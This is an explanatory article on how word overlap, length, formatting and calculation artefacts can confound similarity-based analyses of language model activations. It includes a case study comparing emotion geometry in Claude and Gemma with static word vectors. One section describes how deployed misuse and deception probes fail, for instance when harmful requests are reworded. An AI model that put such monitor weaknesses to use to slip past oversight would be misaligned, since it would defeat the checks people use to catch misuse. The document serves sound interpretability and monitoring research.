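# Auditing Claims About Representational Geometry in Language Models for Low-Level Confounds

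## What a claim about representational geometry says and how it is measured

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among a system's internal states for a set of items. The term comes from neuroscience, where the system is usually a brain region and the items are often pictures. AI safety researchers have applied it to large language models. Some report that a model's internal states for texts about the same value, emotion or persona lie close together, and others that the states line up along an axis with a recognisable meaning, such as unpleasant to pleasant.

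The distances in a finding like this can be measured correctly but attributed to the wrong cause. Texts about the same concept also tend to share words, and often length and layout, and any of these could make their representations close. The first step in judging such a finding is therefore to examine how the texts are turned into distances.

### From a text to a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, typically several thousand, and the list passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design, described in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), each layer adds to the numbers in the list twice. An attention step adds information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and a small feed-forward network adds a further transformation. The token's activation at a given layer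 is the list after that layer.

A text of 50 tokens in a model of 40 layers thus has 2,000 activations, while most analyses need one vector per text. The researcher has to choose a layer and then a rule for the tokens. Wang and colleagues mainly use the last token at the last layer. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the last token is the only one whose activation can reflect the whole text. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the activations of all the tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take a layer from the middle of the model and train probes on it. A probe is a small classifier whose input is activations. Their simplest one multiplies each token's activation x by a weight vector w and averages over the n tokens:

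score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

This gives the same number as applying w once to the mean-pooled vector.

Researchers have not settled on one rule for choosing which tokens to use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-tests eight published probes for truth, lies and deception, and keeps each probe's original choice of token because the choices differ. One probe uses the marker that ends a speaker's turn, another uses every position in the response except the last five tokens, and a third subtracts the activation of "yes" from that of "no".

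That subtraction is a small case of the most common way to make a vector for a concept instead of a text. The researcher averages the activations of texts that have a property and subtracts the average for texts that lack it, which gives a difference-of-means vector. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this method on a robot-control model, and the same steps work for text. It averages the activations within each attempt at a task, takes separate means for the successful and failed attempts, and scales the difference to length one. A new activation's score is its projection onto that vector, or how far it extends in the vector's direction. Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common on average but keeps every average difference between them, including differences nobody intended.

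### From vectors to a matrix

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Take four sentences, two about honesty and two about power:

- A: She told the whole truth.
- B: He told the plain truth.
- C: She took control of everything.
- D: He took control of parliament.

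Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model had activations of only three numbers, and that these sentences came out as A = (2, 2, 1), B = (2, 1, 2), C = (−1, 2, 2) and D = (−2, 2, 1). Every one of these vectors has length 3. For A and B the cosine is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89, and one minus the cosine gives a distance of 0.11. Doing this for every pair fills a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM):

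| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.11 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0 |

The table is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, so it holds six separate numbers. A hypothesis matrix is the same table filled with the distances a theory predicts. If the model sorts sentences only by topic, the distance should be 0 for A–B and C–D and 1 for the other four pairs. The correlation between these six predictions and the six measured distances is 0.88.

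This procedure is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe it in three steps: estimate the activity patterns, compute the RDM, and compare it with other RDMs. They note that when researchers have no reason to expect a linear relation, they often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances. Spearman's correlation is 0.85 on the toy data. RSA is attractive because it doesn't require matching the neurons in one system to those in another. Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, made early use of it to compare language models with one another, with brain scans and with themselves. The RDMs of BERT's first and last layers correlated at only about 0.35.

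A correlation of 0.88 is almost no evidence here, because it comes from only four sentences. The usual test shuffles the sentence labels many times and counts how often a shuffled matrix scores as well as the real one. Four sentences can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a third of all shuffles reproduce the original score exactly. A hundred sentences would give 4,950 distances and a much stronger test. Those distances would still not be independent, since each sentence contributes to 99 of them, which is why the test shuffles sentences rather than distances.

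### Four different claims

Researchers draw at least four conclusions from vectors like these, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim is that a property can be decoded, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. The evidence is accuracy on texts held out from training, because with thousands of numbers per text and only a few hundred texts, a linear boundary can fit almost any labelling of the training texts, even a random one. Held-out accuracy must also be compared with the lexical floor, the score of a classifier given only the words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that predict three labels for the kind of capability a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right 94% of the time, and a word-count classifier did so 83% of the time. On 220 requests with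 misleading surface cues, the figures fell to 60% and 39%. The probes' lead grew from 11 to 21 points, so they do pick up something besides vocabulary, but their accuracy fell by about a third when the vocabulary was misleading.

A claim that items form clusters by category is stronger than a claim that a line can separate the categories. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw ten hypothetical geometries. In one of them, all the items sit in a single cloud, but a line still divides them correctly by category, so decoding would succeed without any clusters. Evidence for clusters has to come from the distances between items. Items of one category must lie closer to each other than to the rest in the full space, not just in a two-dimensional plot.

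Claims about a leading axis usually rest on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the items spread out most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. One example is the Assistant Axis, a reported direction in the space of model personas. PCA doesn't label these directions, so researchers have to interpret them using other evidence, ideally ratings that people made independently of the model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) does this for six emotion vectors in models that process both text and images. Across 21 combinations of model and stimulus source, positions on the first component had a median correlation of 0.90 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), with a range from 0.47 to 0.98. The second component matched ratings of arousal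 much less consistently. With only six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Six points also span at most five dimensions once their average is removed, so any two components would hold 40% of the variance even if all five were equal. This makes it less striking that the first two held over half in every set.

The fullest claim is that the whole matrix matches a human or theoretical one. This can be false even when decoding works well. Kriegeskorte and Kievit cite a brain-imaging study of colour in which the early visual area V1 held enough information to tell the colours apart, but only the later area V4 arranged them as people perceive them. The evidence for a full match is an RDM correlation that passes the shuffling test and is higher than the correlations for rival matrices. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) includes a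 rival matrix in its design from the start.

It trains models on toy languages with fully known rules, so one hypothesis matrix can represent only meaning and another only the label the model has to output. It then tracks how well the models' representations fit each matrix.

Natural language offers no such certainty. The obvious comparison there is a static embedding baseline, which repeats the same analysis on fixed word vectors that ignore context. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares each word's nearest neighbours inside a model with its neighbours according to the model's own answers in a word-choice task. The overlap was 0.20 for the five nearest neighbours and 0.29 for the nearest 200. FastText's fixed word vectors reached 0.15 and 0.21 without any access to the model, so word vectors alone could produce most of the apparent match.

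Two representations can differ in shape even when their RDMs correlate almost perfectly. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a doughnut and flattened them into a ring. The two RDMs correlated at 0.986, although a doughnut's surface has two independent loops and a ring has one.

### What a low-level confound is

The four toy sentences confound topic with word overlap. A and B share "told", "the" and "truth", while C and D share "took", "control" and "of". If we define the distance between two sentences as the fraction of their five words that they do not share, we get a second hypothesis matrix that ignores honesty and power, with 0.4 for A–B and C–D and either 0.8 or 1.0 for the other pairs. This matrix correlates with the activation RDM at 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the matrix based on topic, and the two hypothesis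 matrices correlate with each other at 0.94. We could not tell from four sentences which matrix accounts for the geometry, and four hundred sentences built the same way would hardly help.

Shared wording is a low-level confound here because it is a surface property of the texts that varies with the concept under study and could produce the pattern by itself. Digits, length and layout can also be confounds. A confounded test cannot distinguish a model that represents the concept from one that represents only the surface property, so finding a confound does not show that the model lacks the concept.

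The worry is justified because wording has a large effect on activations. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares pairs that share a word form but not a meaning (the bank of a river and a bank that lends money) with pairs that share a meaning but not a word form. In nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the pairs that shared a word form had higher cosine similarity.

### Why safety work depends on the difference

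Companies already run safety tools on activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a tool that translates activations into text, which the company used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months, and that improving and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly had become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without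 writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only what they write may catch less.

Steering tools use the same kind of direction, but add it to the activations to push the model's behaviour towards the concept. If a vector for honesty partly represents vocabulary, adding it also pushes the model towards that vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues' probes separated malicious from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on data like the training data. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, mostly scoring above 95%. On different datasets, the probes could do much worse. The accuracy of one probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, so the probe missed about seven in ten.

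They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one such set, the Llama probe still flagged about four in five requests as malicious. After GPT-4o reworded these requests, the probe classified 96% of them correctly, which suggests that the phrasing caused the errors. Individual words also mattered, since harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, were flagged as malicious 40 to 80% of the time.

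Probes for deception have a similar weakness. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, tests published deception probes on cases where a model produces falsehoods with no intent to deceive: open sarcasm, a game where every answer must be wrong, an actor's lines, and a translation. The probes often fired in these cases.

However, Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single pair of datasets, and a probe trained on such narrow data is more likely to learn shortcuts. Better methods recover some of the loss. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of anchor texts. When tested on a different set of mathematics problems, probes built this way beat a standard probe by 7.4 points, even though the model had also changed. The gains did not extend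 reliably to probes for harmful content. Kramár and colleagues found that a better probe design solved the problem of long inputs, but that broad reliability also required training on varied data. Varying the data has limits, because developers can only vary the features that someone has thought to look for.

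## How words, numbers and formatting shape a similarity matrix

Surface properties affect a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) in a few ways, most of which can be traced with simple arithmetic. Some effects come from the words, length or layout of the texts. Others come from the network, where some features take up far more of the representational space than others, or from the researcher's calculation.

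### Words

Each layer only adds to a token's activation, so the token's fixed initial vector stays in the sum at every later layer unless a layer cancels it. Two texts that contain the word "truth" start with the same vector for that word, whatever the sentences mean.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of this identity survives. They took 78 English word forms that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", and recorded the activation at the word itself in at least ten sentences of each kind. They then split each activation into parts:

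activation = overall average + word + class + word-in-class + context

The word part is what all uses of "walk" have in common, and the class part is what all verbs have in common. The word-in-class part is whatever else is typical of "walk" as a verb, and context is the remainder. They repeated this with 49 nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. At the last layer of six models, with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the variance divided as follows:

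| Part | Share of a token's variance |
|---|---|
| Word | 19–38% |
| Class | 1–3% |
| Word-in-class | 2–8% |
| Context | 56–72% |

Word identity accounted for roughly 7 to 24 times as much variance as grammatical class. A concept such as honesty might account for more variance than grammatical class does. Word identity's share of the variance also fell as the models grew (for nouns and verbs, from 36% to 26% in one family and from 22% to 19% in the other), so it may be smaller in the much larger models that safety researchers study. It probably doesn't disappear, since *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found the effect of a shared word form at every layer, even in its largest models.

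Averaging over tokens does not remove the effect. Take two texts of n different words each, with k words in common, and subtract the overall average from every activation. If different words have unrelated vectors and the context parts are unrelated too, only the shared words contribute to the similarity of the mean-pooled vectors:

cosine ≈ (k/n) × w

Here w is the word's share of the variance. With the shares above, two texts that have half their words in common would have a cosine of about 0.1 to 0.2. Cosines this small can still matter in RSA, because it compares the pattern of distances and ignores their scale. If nothing else about the texts varies systematically, a matrix that follows word overlap will match any hypothesis that groups the texts the same way. Fixed word vectors would produce the same pattern.

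Texts on the same topic commonly share vocabulary. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this overlap can distort similarity scores and any evaluation that relies on them. The problem also affects tests that seem to require generalisation. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examines probes for grammatical errors that also work on other sets of sentences with the same type of error. These sets also have surface similarities, and the probes' accuracy correlated with how many words two sets shared and how closely their sentence lengths matched.

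### Length, position and layout

Differences in text length can create a cluster even without differences in vocabulary. The activations at a given layer usually share a large common component, and averaging over more tokens brings a text's vector closer to it. Suppose the squared length of this component equals the variance of single tokens around it. Averaging n unrelated tokens divides that variance by n, so two texts of 10 tokens have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 1/10) = 0.91. Two texts of 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.99, and a 10-token text and a 100-token text have a cosine of 0.95. If a researcher's texts about power were ten times as long as the texts about honesty, the power texts would form a tight cluster regardless of their content. Subtracting the average activation before computing cosines removes most of this effect, but not every analysis includes this step.

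Position also matters. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small transformers to report eight properties of a string of letters, one after another. Properties reported earlier generally took up more of the variance, although the order was unrelated to their content.

A template that all the texts share, such as the frame of a multiple-choice question, mostly raises every similarity by a similar amount. Templates become a confound when they differ between categories, for example when the security items come from one questionnaire and the kindness items from another. Probes for evaluation awareness (whether a model registers that someone is testing it) have this problem because tests and ordinary requests tend to look different. Multiple-choice questions with the same answer letter may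 also end up close together if the researcher uses the last token, where the model is about to produce the letter.

*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) checks for template effects in questionnaire items by comparing the usual similarity matrix with several alternatives. One is predicted from surface features alone, including shared words, character sequences and length. Another drops every token that occurs in at least half of the items. A third replaces each item with the average of 30 rewrites that keep the meaning but are not allowed to use the questionnaire's stock phrases. If the clusters persist in the third matrix, the original wording cannot be their only source.

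Researchers often have a language model write their test texts, one batch per concept. The model may reuse openings, names and settings within a batch, so texts on the same concept may be similar for reasons other than the concept. Having one model rewrite the texts may not fix this, because thirty rewrites could all share that model's habits. Texts from several authors are a better safeguard, because the researcher can check whether two texts on the same concept by different authors still have similar representations.

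### A few large coordinates

Cosine similarity adds up products over thousands of coordinates, and a few coordinates can dominate the sum. For example, an activation might have 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining coordinate is 50 in texts that contain a line break and 0 in all others. Two texts with line breaks then have a cosine of about 2,500/(2,500 + 4,095) = 0.38, while every other pair has a cosine near zero, so this one coordinate makes the texts with line breaks form a cluster.

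Real transformers have a few coordinates with unusually large averages and variances. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before their analysis, and also reported the results without this step. In the largest Pythia model, the share of the word-in-class part hardly changed, but the measured overlap between the word and class directions rose more than fourfold, from 0.0055 to 0.0234. In the other family almost nothing changed. Because the effect of rescaling depends on the model and the measure, a researcher has to run the analysis both ways.

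The number of units that carry a feature has a similar effect. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), two networks with the same underlying axes can have arbitrarily different RDMs if they devote different numbers of units to each axis.

### The case of numbers

Numbers make a good test case because the distance between any two can be measured exactly, both in meaning and in spelling. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, which took a million ratings per model. These ratings are answers to a prompt rather than activations, but they fill a similarity matrix in the same way.

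The researchers compared this matrix with two hypotheses. Edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string of digits into the other. Log-linear distance depends only on size:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

This works out to one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (The published formula adds 0.0001 to both numbers, so that zero has a logarithm.) It reflects the way people judge numbers, since 1 and 2 seem further apart than 101 and 102. The two hypotheses disagree sharply about 199, 200 and 299:

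| Pair | Edit distance | Log-linear distance |
|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 199 and 299 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 200 and 299 | 2 | 0.33 |

By size, 199 and 200 are nearly identical. By spelling, they are as different as two three-digit numbers can be.

Marjieh and colleagues then fitted the ratings with each distance separately and with both together. They also repeated the experiment with each number wrapped in "int( )", which programmers use for whole numbers, or in "str( )", which they use for text. The table gives R², the share of variance explained, averaged over the six models:

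| Prompt | Log-linear only | Edit distance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int( ) | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str( ) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Numerical size explains most of the pattern, and spelling explains about 12 more points in the plain version. The separate values for size and spelling sum to more than their combined value because numbers of similar size often share digits. The wrappers changed the relative effects of size and spelling in the expected direction, but even "int( )" did not remove the effect of spelling.

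Each of these numbers is a single token in all six models, so 199 and 299 share no tokens. The models must have learned how the tokens are spelled. A researcher who checked only for shared tokens would have found none and wrongly ruled out a surface confound.

Three of the models also rated the same numbers in base 4 and base 8. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of variance explained by size alone fell from 78% in base 10 to 34% in base 4, while the share explained by edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. For GPT-4o, the share for size fell from 43% to 30%, and the share for edit distance rose from 36% to 43%. Models may rely more on the digits when the value is hard to work out. However, numbers in this range have up to five digits in base 4, so the models may also have read them as several tokens, some of them shared between numbers.

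The researchers trained two linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt: a size probe to predict log-linear distance and a spelling probe to predict edit distance. The size probe's output correlated at 0.92 with log-linear distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. The spelling probe's output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and at 0.53 with log-linear distance. Some of this mixing is inevitable because the two distances are related, but the activations clearly carry information about both size and spelling.

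A model whose similarity matrix has a strong spelling component doesn't necessarily make mistakes. The researchers told the models that they needed a concentration of, say, 785 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar digits 37% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.02% of the time, even though spelling explained far more of its ratings than of Llama 3.1 70B's.

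Spelling has a greater influence in embedding models, which companies train to place texts with similar meanings close together for uses such as search. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. In 19 models, similarity followed how the numbers were written more closely than their values. The margin was sometimes small, and mixing integers with decimals makes spelling and format hard to separate. But among pairs of integers alone, similarity followed character edit distance more closely than numerical distance in all 24 models. In the two models studied most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

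Opitz and Michail tested on a related benchmark whether the size information is present but cosine similarity gives it too little weight. They trained a regression to reweight the coordinates, and average agreement with the true order of distances rose only from 33 to 36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

### When two explanations predict the same matrix

The numbers 199, 200 and 299 are useful because edit distance and log-linear distance order their pairs differently. With 211, 212 and 899, both measures put the first two close together and the third far away, so a system that responds only to digits and one that responds only to size would produce RDMs that correlate at 1.00. On 199, 200 and 299, the two RDMs would correlate at −0.87. Three distances are far too few for a real test, but the same thing can happen with thousands.

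In a second-order confound, two systems use different features, but those features vary together across the chosen items, so the distances do too. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with imaginary objects on a plane. In one system, similarity depends on the straight-line distance between two objects, and in the other it depends only on the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, the two measures happen to agree and the RDMs correlate strongly. For dogs and airplanes, the correlation is low, although neither system has changed. The paper calls the first result a mimic effect and the second a modulation effect.

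*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that such confounds probably exist in the image sets that researchers have used to compare neural networks with brains. A study of values in a language model runs the same risk when it compares activations with a human or theoretical similarity matrix. As with the toy sentences about honesty and power, the researcher needs items for which the explanations predict different similarities, and adding more texts of the same kind would not help.

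### Why easy features dominate

Even when a network uses two features equally, they rarely have equal weight in its RDM. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to compute two features of strings of 32 ones and zeros: an easy one, whether a particular digit was a one, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four other digits were ones. The network computed both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

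This bias misleads RSA, in which two networks that each computed two hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance gave much the same results. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, while making a feature rarer in the training data reduced its share. The bias is not universal, since one type of image network favoured shape over colour even though it learned colour more easily.

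If language models behave similarly, a surface property such as the presence of a word could dominate the similarity matrix even when a more abstract property, such as whether a statement is honest, drives the model's behaviour. A matrix that mostly reflects wording is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the abstract property.

The matrix can also change while the function stays the same. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four model neurons that together encode a direction on a circle, each responding to one half of it. If all four are rotated by the same angle φ, a decoder can still recover every direction exactly. But the similarity between the responses to two directions at right angles is sin φ × cos φ, which varies from 0 to 0.5. The researchers found the same effect in 1,000 networks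 trained to reconstruct rotated images of a handwritten character. The more two networks differed in this arbitrary angle, the less similar they looked. The angle had no clear relation to the quality of the reconstruction.

In their simple model, the effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added, and with 16 neurons the similarity varies by only 0.025. Language models have thousands of units, and texts about values have no obvious symmetry like that of a circle, so the direct threat is probably modest. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives the general point wider support by showing that, in deep linear networks, RSA reliably reflects shared function only when some constraint forces a unique similarity matrix.

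### Structure that the calculation creates

A construction artefact can appear even when the texts contain no confound. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that hierarchies have a characteristic shape in Google's Gemma model. The vector for "animal" was at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and related categories formed the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. Critics ran the same analysis on five categories of random words and also found right angles and simplices.

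Part of the explanation is that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.022 for the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions. Simplices are also unsurprising, since any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

The right angle between a category and the step to its subcategory has a further source. The analysis first rescaled the word vectors so that they had equal variance in every direction, which tends to push different words towards right angles. Suppose that it did so perfectly and gave every word vector the same length L. Let P be the average of p animal words, and M the average of those that name mammals. Each mammal word also appears in the longer list, so P·M = L²/p. P·P is L²/p as well, and therefore

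P·(M − P) = 0

The proof never uses the meaning of the words. Any list and any part of it would give the same right angle.

The paper's authors responded with stronger baselines. Shuffled words did reproduce the right angles when the shorter list was part of the longer one. When they estimated the two vectors from separate words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled categories but remained for the real hierarchy. Some of the reported structure may therefore be real, but separating it from the part created by the calculation required a comparison with meaningless categories.

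## Emotion and pain geometry compared with static word vectors

Researchers can use meaningless categories to find structure that comes from the calculation, and a static embedding baseline to find structure that comes from vocabulary. For the baseline, they rerun a published analysis on the same texts with fixed word vectors in place of the model's activations. In 2026, several researchers did this for two prominent claims about inner states in language models, one about emotion and one about pain.

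### What a match shows

The fixed vectors can come from a separate system such as GloVe, word2vec or fastText, which gives each word a few hundred numbers that summarise which other words tend to occur near it. They can also come from the model's own table of input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. Either way, the researcher represents a text by averaging its words' vectors. That average is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", and "sharp" contributes the same vector to "a sharp pain" as to "a sharp suit".

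If static word vectors reproduce a geometric finding, the choice of words alone is enough to produce the structure, so the finding is not evidence that the model worked anything out from context. The model may still represent more than this, since some structure from the input embeddings should survive in later layers even if the model computes something much richer. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, treats the baseline's score as a lower bound on what word associations can supply.

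When a language model outperforms static word vectors, part of the gap may reflect better word associations rather than a representation of the situation that the text describes. The model's activations have thousands of coordinates, while these word vectors have 300. The model has also usually been trained on far more text, and researchers often pick the best of its many layers.

### The geometry of 171 emotions

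The emotion claim comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. In each story a character feels the emotion, but they told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms.

The researchers recorded Claude's activations about two-thirds of the way through the network and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onwards. For each emotion, they took the mean over its stories and subtracted the mean over all emotions, which gave 171 difference-of-means vectors. They then removed from these vectors the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues, using enough directions to account for half of that variance.

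The first principal component of the cleaned vectors accounted for about 27% of the variance, and positions on it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second accounted for about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how activated or agitated a person feels). Both correlations use the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 set of ratings. Similar emotions clustered together, such as fear with panic, and the layout was fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards.

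A story written under a ban on naming an emotion can still contain the words that usually accompany that name. Barenholtz points to the study's sample story for "desperate", in which a man faces arrest, has no job and has been abandoned by his wife. Words for such events often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text, so averaged word vectors could place the story close to that emotion without representing the man's situation.

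### Hollowell's replication in Gemma

Anthropic's researchers did not release their stories or code. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories and applied the published method to Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Hollowell used the base version, which Google has not trained to act as an assistant. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. None of them named that emotion.

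The geometry came out much as it had in Claude. Hollowell then repeated every step with Gemma's input embeddings for the same stories, without running a single layer:

| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| First component's correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component's correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance on the first two components | 23.1% and 14.5% | 26.7% and 13.4% |
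| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Similarity matrix's agreement with layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |

Much of the structure that makes the published geometry look meaningful is already present in the left-hand column, before any layer has related one word to another. Near-synonyms are close together, and a valence axis has begun to appear. The network's clearest contributions are a stronger match with valence and nearly all of the match with arousal.

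*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell's follow-up, repeats the comparison in six Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Valence correlations rose from 0.48–0.51 for the embeddings to 0.71–0.78 at the analysis layers, and arousal correlations rose from 0.12–0.18 to 0.36–0.67. Both increases appeared in every model, but the six models are closely related, and Hollowell tested them on the same stories and 45 ratings.

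Without the cleaning step, the baseline embeddings of the four smaller models had almost no correlation with valence (0.03 to 0.07). A researcher who skipped cleaning would have concluded that the embeddings held no valence axis and credited the whole axis to the network.

Hollowell concludes that the network has to construct arousal in its layers. That may be too strong, because the table shows only that arousal is missing from the second component of the embeddings. Earlier studies by Hollis and colleagues, which Hollowell cites, recovered human arousal ratings from static word vectors even though arousal was not among their leading components. Gemma's layers may therefore amplify a distinction that the embeddings already contain. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, since it aligns with the second component only in the later layers and only when the analysis includes all 171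 emotions.

### How high is 0.882?

To compare two stages of the network, Hollowell lists the cosines between all pairs of emotions at each stage and then takes the cosine between the two lists. This can produce a high number from nothing, because it does not subtract each list's average first. Suppose two similarity matrices were completely unrelated, but the entries of both averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The cosine between them would still be

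0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.90

Pearson's correlation, which does subtract the averages, would be zero. Raw activations usually share a large component, which gives their similarity matrices a high average, so an uncentred figure such as 0.882 is suspect until someone has checked it.

Here the inflation is probably negligible. Each emotion's vector is a difference from the mean of all emotions, so the 171 vectors add up to zero. The dot products of all pairs, counting each vector with itself, then add up to zero as well:

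(v₁ + … + v₁₇₁) · (v₁ + … + v₁₇₁) = 0

If the vectors have similar lengths, their cosines also average about zero, leaving little to subtract. When Hollowell compared the layers using Pearson's correlation instead, no value changed by more than about 0.00004. The embedding vectors went through the same subtraction, so using Pearson's correlation should barely change their values either.

The 0.882 is also less impressive because the largest component dominates a similarity matrix, where each component contributes in proportion to the square of its share of the variance. Given the distribution of variance that Hollowell reports for this model, the valence component accounts for roughly 60% of the squared similarities at layer 31 and the arousal component for about 15%. Two matrices can therefore agree well even if one has almost no arousal axis.

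The figure is also lower than the agreement the method can reach. In the follow-up, Hollowell resampled the stories many times and found that 95% of the pairs of matrices from the same model agreed at 0.9976 or higher. Matrices from different Gemma 2 models agreed at 0.992 to 0.996. By this measure, Gemma's embeddings differ from its layer 31 far more than the 2-billion-parameter model differs from the 27-billion-parameter one.

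Most of that difference arises between layers 22 and 26. Average agreement with layer 31 was 0.89 over the first 12 layers and 0.90 over the next ten, barely above that of the embeddings. It averaged 0.999 over layers 27 to 34, then fell to about 0.95 in the last five layers. Measuring the geometry in an early layer would have revealed little beyond what the embeddings supply.

### Where the emotion vectors peak

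Researchers often support labeling a vector "fear" by showing the passages on which it scores highest. Hollowell scored 47,274 documents that were not used to build the vectors and found the highest-scoring token for each emotion's vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The share of irrelevant top tokens may be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining words fitted the emotion.

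Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors do peak on content words more often than random directions do. The peaks on numerals come from a dataset that replaces people's names with markers such as NAME_1. In a phrase like "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the highest score fell on the digit, although only the surrounding text expressed the emotion. A fixed vector for "1" would score the same in every document, so these peaks hint at contextual processing, though they may also come from the odd format of the markers.

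The vectors respond to more than emotion names. Among the 3,420 top documents (20 for each emotion), only 148 contained the emotion's name, and the peak fell on the name in nine of those. But not all the vectors detect separate emotions. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors (320 in total) had only 72 distinct peaks, many of them descriptions of a racing heart.

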